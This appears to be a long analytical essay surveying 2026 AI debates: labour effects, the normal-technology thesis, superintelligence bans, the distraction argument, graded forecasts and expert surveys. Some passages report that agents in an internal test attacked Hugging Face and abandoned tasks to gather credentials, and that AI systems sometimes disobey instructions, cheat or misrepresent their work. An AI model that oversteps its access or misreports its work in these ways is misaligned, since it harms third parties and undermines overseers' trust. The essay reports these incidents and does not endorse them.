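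The employment figures are less clear. In an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. That month The Batch (2026), an AI newsletter, declared that there would be "no AI jobpocalypse" and called stories of mass unemployment irresponsible. But national averages can hide losses in small groups. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". Firms can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, so this gap could be an early sign of wider job losses, but it could also remain confined to first jobs.

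These figures all describe the early years of adoption, when a fast transition and a slow one would look much alike. In a reply called *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. The blogger concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but considers it more important whether AI will change what it means to be human.

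AI capability could also jump. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, but also METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the later stages would still take time. They would be wrong about the timescale if profits and employment began to change as quickly as big companies' use of agents has.

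### Harms that do not wait for adoption

The economic argument is less useful for judging danger, because an attacker can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They were replying to Thompson, who accepts their economics but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restricting what companies may release.

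They argue instead for resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand attacks, whoever carries them out. Their precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws, which has outperformed unaided people for years and which anyone can download. Defenders gained more from it than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The equivalent for AI would be helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own flaws before attackers do, and screening orders for the materials needed to make a biological weapon. They think restricting access to models would help for only a few months, since freely downloadable models are not far behind the best ones.

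They acknowledge as a weak point that the American government has done little of this work. If that continues, places like hospitals will remain vulnerable, even if resilience would have been the better policy.

The July attack on Hugging Face raises a different problem. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their thesis as the claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test, before any customer was involved. Running an agent with a route to the internet could count as a kind of deployment, but then deployment begins inside the laboratory, and outside institutions have much less time to react.

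AI companies can also adopt their own tools without waiting for customers, regulators or hospitals, which matters if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference lecture, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, and explained why he is not very worried about recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that improving its own design does not let a system remove external limits, such as the cost of experiments on people. In a footnote, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

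The evidence on that point is mixed. In two case studies from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which suggests that AI can speed up research considerably without being able to run it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on limits outside the laboratory, and neither the case studies nor METR's finding settles whether those limits would hold.

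### Whether current methods will stall

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people, and interest in the normal-technology essay surged. Within a month, The New York Times ran three opinion pieces that discussed the essay at length, one by David Wallace-Wells, one by Ezra Klein, and one by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Selina Xu. Schmidt and Xu argued that Silicon Valley was too fixated on building AGI, whose arrival date nobody knows, while China focused on using existing AI. Their advice about priorities could be good even if AI kept improving rapidly.

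Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion in the same newspaper in September, taking GPT-5 as further evidence that making language models bigger would not produce AGI. It was fair to say that GPT-5 fell short of its publicity. But a company designs a product for its customers and its budget, so a disappointing product is weak evidence of what the underlying method could achieve.

Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea that GPT-5 showed where AI is heading, even though that idea brought them readers. In their guide, they described GPT-5 as an effort to make ChatGPT easier to use. The main new feature for most people was a switch that chose the right model automatically, which greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Narayanan and Kapoor called it strange that one product update should change anyone's view of AI's future. They also said that a breakthrough announced the next day should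 not count against their view, since they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly.

The method claim needs an argument about how language models work. Marcus holds that these models learn statistical patterns without building dependable models of the world, so that more data and computing power will leave the same kinds of error in place. He wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has offered a mathematical reason for doubt. If each token that a model writes has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and these chances are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

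P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1%. By this argument, models should almost always fail at long tasks.

The assumptions behind LeCun's argument fail when a model can notice a mistake and go back to correct it. The Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines. If a fatal error occurred only once in a million lines, the formula would still put the chance of a correct proof at about one in 24 million. But a system that writes proofs in Lean can discard any line the checker rejects and try again, so errors need not accumulate. Where no checker exists, LeCun's argument still partly holds, which is consistent with Naam's finding that agents became highly reliable only on short research tasks.

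Whether AI has avoided the predicted stall therefore depends partly on what counts as the current method. Marcus can say that a language model working with a proof checker is a hybrid of the kind he has long recommended. That would be a fair point about the science, but it would not support a forecast that AI companies will get stuck, because they are free to add such tools and have done so. Models also kept improving well beyond GPT-5, which counts against the claim that progress plateaued in 2025.

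LeCun's claim is narrower and harder to test. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He now runs a company pursuing another approach, so he also has a commercial interest in the claim. Even if he is right, AI could still transform the economy or cause a disaster, since neither requires a machine to match people at everything. Newport acknowledges the potential for harm in the title of *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which he wrote the day after the warnings from Anthropic's staff to argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence.

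### Whether superintelligence makes sense

The online magazine Persuasion published both sides of this dispute in the summer of 2026. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argued that companies are trying to build autonomous systems far more capable than people, that nobody knows how to control such systems, and that governments should therefore ban them. He runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the issue. He thinks countries could enforce a ban because satellites can see large data centres and advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the best chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of these chips.

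Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, replied in July with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* in Persuasion. He disputed three assumptions that he sees behind the fear of superintelligence.

He first objects that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so it makes no sense to say that a machine has more of it than a person. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, similarly complains that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, because people have always extended their abilities with tools and will use AI in the same way. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people working with AI. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to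 act against their own interests.

But they think the problem remains even if the word is dropped. They ask how much power a system has to change its surroundings, and they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The danger then depends on whether people let capable systems acquire power. Nolan Higdon, a media scholar, goes further in a column for Random Lengths News, arguing that AI is dangerous because it is unintelligent and companies have put it in charge of important decisions anyway.

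Kaplan next argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because almost every process reaches a limit. He gives the example of a web browser whose loading time falls from ten seconds to one second, then to a tenth of a second, but which can never deliver a page before the user asks for it. The example shows that improvement has a limit, but not that the limit is low. The browser still became a hundred times faster, and an AI researcher that improved by the same factor before levelling off would still worry Miotti.

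Kaplan's last objection is that computers have no goals beyond those people give them. A day after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, he cited it as a case in which the system "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results". The August investigations found that some agents dropped their own tasks to collect credentials for the group, which contradicts his account. Kaplan calls any departure from a person's intentions a bug. That may be the right word, but Miotti's argument requires only a sufficiently capable system with a bad enough bug, not one that comes to hate people.

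Kaplan is more persuasive about the ban. A treaty needs a definition that inspectors can apply, and no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from an advanced one, or dangerous research from other research. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all advanced AI research and lose its benefits. His main example is self-driving cars, which he thinks could prevent 80% to 90% of the harm from road accidents. This is a poor example because self-driving cars already exist and don't need superintelligence, but his concern about how to define what is banned still stands.

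He also notes that a data centre visible from space might be used to stream films or process shopping orders. Satellite monitoring would have to be followed by inspections or records of chip sales. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, which he sees as a reason to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the same prospect that society should not depend on restrictions, because a single technical advance could defeat them and leave it unprepared and exposed.

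### The distraction argument

Kaplan ends by saying that apocalyptic claims distract from regulation, a complaint much older than his essay. Academics including Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, have made it. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

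*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment. Investment did rise, but the release of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract investment, critics would still have to show that more investment leads people to neglect present harms.

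*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts individual readers from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

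Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

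The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had none, adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
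| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If frightening headlines distracted people from immediate harm, the seven results for immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in the same rating, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Participants in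 every group also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

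The experiments measured opinions after one brief exposure, two years before the warnings of September 2026, so they cannot show what months of such coverage would do. Participants could also report more worry about every risk at once, whereas editors have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings, so covering extinction means leaving out something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

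Some evidence about institutions counts against the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In Allaham and colleagues' news sample, existential risk came far behind societal harms such as job losses. Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He had expected campaigners on extinction to draw policymakers away from those working on present harms, but from President Biden's 2023 executive order onwards he saw each side benefit from the other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His examples come from American policy before 2026. A better test would compare hearing time, research grants and newsroom assignments before and after a wave of warnings, and could start with September 2026.

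## How predictions in the commentary have turned out

Enthusiasts and sceptics accuse each other of predicting badly, and both can find examples among the thousands of forecasts about AI, so a fair list needs a selection rule set in advance. The ten predictions below all date from 2024 or later. In each, a named person or group publicly predicted what AI would do, or how much people would use it, by a certain time, and outsiders can check the outcome.

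This rule puts people who make specific predictions at a disadvantage. It excludes most of the commentators who saw a plateau after GPT-5 in late 2025, because they seldom said which measure would stop rising or for how long. Those who gave no date can still say that the plateau is coming, but the claim was wrong as a forecast for the following year. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 alone rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September 2026.

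Three of the verdicts, on Musk, on Altman and on Amodei's forecast about code, match those in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The site names no author and uses AI models to check its grades. By September it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted only one as a success, but it collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably also the least cautious.

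| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 421 forecasters, around January 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI will have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion (median) | End of 2025 | Too low: $30.4 billion |
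| Demis Hassabis, early 2025 | Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem | Mid-2026 | Missed; OpenAI announced a solution in September |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI could plausibly surpass people across a meaningful range of cognitive tasks by 2027 | End of 2027 | Open, but behind schedule in February 2026 |
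| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years | May 2030 at the latest | Open |
| Mustafa Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar computer tasks within 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 | Open |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | There is a 10% chance that someone solves another Millennium problem this year | End of 2026 | Too low, if the Riemann proof counts |
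| Terence Tao, October 2026 | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050 | 2050 | Too slow by 24 years |

Musk might dispute his verdict, because he announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, which by his own account made him less than eleven months late. Several of the others hedged with "may", "might" or "could". Hassabis gave no probability, so nobody can say how wrong he was. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September, so Hassabis was wrong about the company but only about two months out on the date.

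### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027*, a scenario by five researchers from the AI Futures Project, has AI agents speeding up progress in 2025 and 2026 and AGI arriving in 2027, followed by two possible endings. In February 2026 the researchers published a formal assessment of their predictions so far. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they estimated progress had been roughly two thirds as fast as they expected, and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

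The early end of that range comes from stretching the scenario's timeline to match progress at two-thirds speed. The 32 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 become 48, ending in April 2029. The delay could easily be longer, because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, so slow early progress also postpones the later acceleration.

Few forecasters grade their own predictions in public, and these forecasters reported a result that counted against them. But they made the assessment only ten months into the scenario. METR has since found a time horizon close to its fastest trend line and a doubled pace at Anthropic, so the gap between the scenario and actual progress may have narrowed. The scenario presented AGI in 2027 as plausible, so a 2027 without AGI would be evidence against that claim but wouldn't refute it.

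### Forecasts of mathematical results

Predictions about mathematics are easier to check than those in most fields, because a proof has a date and doesn't need to be adopted for the forecast to come true. Almost all forecasts of when the Riemann Hypothesis would be solved were too late. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected a solution in December 2059, according to a copy of Metaculus' *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the site's predicted date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to 2035 just before the proof. He adds that many users don't update their predictions, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

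Tao made his remark 35 days before the announcement. In the version Mowshowitz reprints, he said the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he suggested people and AI together might solve it by 2050. Mathematicians had generally expected the hypothesis to stand for several more decades, according to ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu*, so his guess was not unusual.

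A few people did better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won six weeks before the deadline. In January 2025, 182 people answering Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* put the chance at 58%. But ten months later, 61 Metaculus users answering a differently worded question expected the next solution in September 2031. An article that cites "the forecasters" may therefore be citing only the people who answered one question.

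The 10% estimate came from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Understanding AI reports that they gave this probability to the solution of any additional Millennium problem by the end of the year. Forecasters grade such estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

B = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best score is 0, the worst is 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does.

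A score of 0.81 is terrible. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters averaged 0.081 in October 2025 and the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. But one bad score doesn't show that 10% was a bad forecast. If someone gives ten events a 10% chance each and one of them happens, as expected, the average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, close to what superforecasters usually achieve. We would need results from a run of similar questions to show that superforecasters consistently underrate AI in mathematics. Tao's guess has no Brier score because he attached no probability to it.

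AI models did no better when asked about the proof without being told it existed. Mowshowitz describes how Claude put the chance at 0.05% for a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later recognised that its largest mistake was not asking why anyone would suddenly be interested in the question.

### Why the 10% question may still be open

The superforecasters' score of 0.81 depends on what counts as solving a problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts and superforecasters, had earlier asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved for this question only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says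 so. Because Clay waits two years after publication, he put the chance at only 2% for 2027, but at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

His 2% will probably get a nearly perfect score, although AI helped to produce the proof in 2026. For 2030, experts and superforecasters on the panel both gave medians of about 20%, while Mayland gave 40%. If the Clay institute recognises an AI-assisted solution by then, Mayland will beat the panel with a score of 0.36 to about 0.63. But the institute has recognised only one Millennium problem as solved so far, the Poincaré conjecture, and it made that award seven years after publication. A similar delay would push recognition for the Riemann Hypothesis past 2030, and the panel would then beat Mayland with a score of 0.04 to 0.16.

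The question given a 10% chance presumably has a looser standard than the Clay rules. Those rules would have required a solution to appear by the end of 2024, which would have made 10% far too high. Even with a looser standard, whoever settles the question may wait for more than a computer check. Globes, an Israeli newspaper, relayed a BBC report of 2 December that the Clay institute's official verification was still to come. The institute also had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, because its rules predate AI of this kind.

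Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter still, counting only an AI system "operating independently" whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. At one point the median forecast of its 17 participants was December 2035. Alpöge's part in the 2026 Riemann proof would seem to disqualify it, so the proof doesn't contradict that forecast.

After the proof, the market price on a solution before 2028 to P versus NP, another Millennium problem, rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. Forecasters who have just underestimated progress can overcorrect, so some of their new predictions may also fail.

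### Errors about capability and errors about use

Some of the ten predictions are about what AI can do, and others are about what people do with it. A grader who mixes these up can reach the wrong verdict. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That increase is decisive evidence against his advice, but much weaker evidence on whether the software could read scans better than a person, which was the first half of his claim.

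Suleyman's forecast has the same ambiguity. He told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer. Faster, Please!'s *AI's superintelligence gamble* complains that nobody asked whether he meant that AI would be capable of the work or that businesses would be using it that way. AI could still become capable of the work by August 2027, depending on how reliable it has to be. Such widespread use by then looks very unlikely, since fewer than a quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau this year that they use AI at all.

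Amodei's forecast about jobs can come true only if AI can do the work and employers use it. The low employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fits the forecast. The steady national job figures don't, but he allowed up to five years. Whether his forecast about code has come true depends on whose code is counted, because a company that builds coding models could have AI writing 90% of its code long before banks and hospitals do.

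A survey in which the same people predicted both kinds of change is better evidence than separate quotations. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
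| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

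The survey's respondents predicted benchmark scores well, except for one large error on Cybench. Some had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Respondents had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores considerably while the survey was open, and the survey's organisers later updated the figures shown to them.

Survey respondents made larger errors outside the laboratory. They overestimated public concern roughly threefold and predicted only about half the actual revenue. The survey gave them an outdated revenue figure, but that explains only part of the shortfall. Many respondents assumed revenue would at most triple, which would give only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion.

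The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Epoch's author thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is important because revenue is one of the few direct measures of whether customers find a product useful. But a company can buy a lot of AI before earning anything from it, so the rise in AI companies' revenue doesn't show that their customers' work has changed.

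The respondents were not typical, since most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark scores did little to settle their disagreement about when it will happen.

Forecasts about self-driving cars will soon provide a better test of predictions about use. These cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. For 2027, the median forecast from experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was 7.3%, while Mayland forecast 2.2%, about what the share would be if it doubled every year. He expects regulation and city-by-city expansion to hold the technology back, however good the cars become.

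### Whether the table shows a pattern

Seven of the ten predictions have a result clear enough to compare. All four by company leaders expected progress sooner than it came, and the other three expected it later. If the four early and three late errors had been distributed at random among the seven predictions, company leaders would have made all four early ones one time in 35. This looks like evidence that executives promise too much too soon, which would also suit their interests.

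This pattern is weaker than it looks. The same proof surprised both the superforecasters and Tao, and counting them as one case changes the odds to one in 15. Anyone compiling such a list also knows how the forecasts turned out, even if they follow a rule for choosing which to include. Journalists remember an executive's bold prediction when its date passes, and doubts about a theorem when someone proves it, but they rarely write about a 10% forecast of something that then didn't happen.

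The table shows errors in both directions on both capability and use, so it doesn't show that forecasters underrate what AI can do and overrate how fast people will use it. Musk and Hassabis expected capabilities too early, while Tao and the superforecasters expected them too late. Altman and Amodei expected AI to be used too early, but the revenue forecast was far too low.

Forecasters as a group have a better record in much larger collections of predictions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowd predicted, though the researchers found systematic bias in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

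## How researchers have responded as a body

Columnists who want to cite the whole field rather than one forecaster rely on surveys, joint papers, official assessments and open statements. These often seem to contradict one another, mostly because their organisers put different claims to different people at different times.

### Three surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly the same as in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls it the largest survey of its kind, and all the respondents had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, assuming that science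 continued undisrupted. It gave the same chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116.

Machines that outperform people at every task could also do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first. The gap of 69 years shows how strongly wording affects such answers, and a columnist can quote whichever date suits the argument. The figures on danger offer a similar choice. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But they also gave a median chance of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, a figure that AlexChalk (2025) cites in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

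The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates in a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. The survey had 475 respondents. According to The Decoder, 67% of respondents were academics and 53% were in North America. A panel of 24 researchers had worked on the report since the previous summer.

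Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented doubt about scaling as a verdict on the whole direction of research. But a respondent could expect AGI within a few years and still answer "unlikely" if they thought it required one more new idea. "Scientists agree" also overstates the consensus, since 24% of the 475 respondents, about 114 people, did not answer "unlikely".

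Van der Weij notes on LessWrong that 77% of respondents to the same survey would put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This question was about what researchers should work on, not whether AGI is possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the most recent of the three surveys, reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

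| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | When will unaided machines outperform people at every task? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AAAI | By March 2025 | 475 people, two thirds of them academics | Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Experts from several fields | If AGI exists before 2100, when will it arrive? | Median 2050 |

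### What the 2050 figure means

The institute set a high standard for AGI. The system must be on sale to the public, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An unreleased model would fail this test however capable it was, and so would a system that excelled at AI research but could not match a good lawyer. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin well before AGI as the institute defines it, and a columnist who cites 2050 as proof that such an explosion is decades away has misread the survey.

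Even the institute's announcement describes the standard in two ways. A footnote defines AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher bar for human performance than the other description but requires a narrower range of work.

Experts gave a median year of 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which they considered 80% likely. Their answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, or about 60% overall. A straight line between those two overall chances reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

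The institute asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, so each expert was predicting other experts' opinions. It had used similar wording in earlier surveys, and in November 2025, after critics complained, it corrected a report that had presented such answers as plain probabilities.

The panel also answered a question closer to the meaning of transformative AI, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The last two figures add up to about a one-in-three chance that AI will match or exceed agriculture, although the experts' other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose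 because the one-in-three figure is an average and the 20% figure comes from medians, but it suggests that some panellists think AI could transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

Some of these answers were out of date almost immediately. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Even at the slowest of METR's three trend rates, doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

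A recently published survey may contain old answers. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, more than a year before coding agents became a major story. A writer who presents it as the field's reaction to 2026 would be citing answers given before the events of that year.

### The paper by 22 authors

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues published their paper on an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

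They begin with AI's progress and failures so far. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems can now do AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks of a few seconds. One automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than in the main programme. But AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can.

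They write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously". The 2028 date comes from the fastest of METR's trend rates, according to an endnote. Extending that rate from Claude Opus 4.5 gives tasks of about four years by mid-2028 at METR's 50% success standard, or about four months at its 80% standard. The paper's "several months" therefore fits the 80% standard, although the paper does not specify which one it uses.

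They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. At that rate, the models could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people a frontier company employs now. The estimate assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

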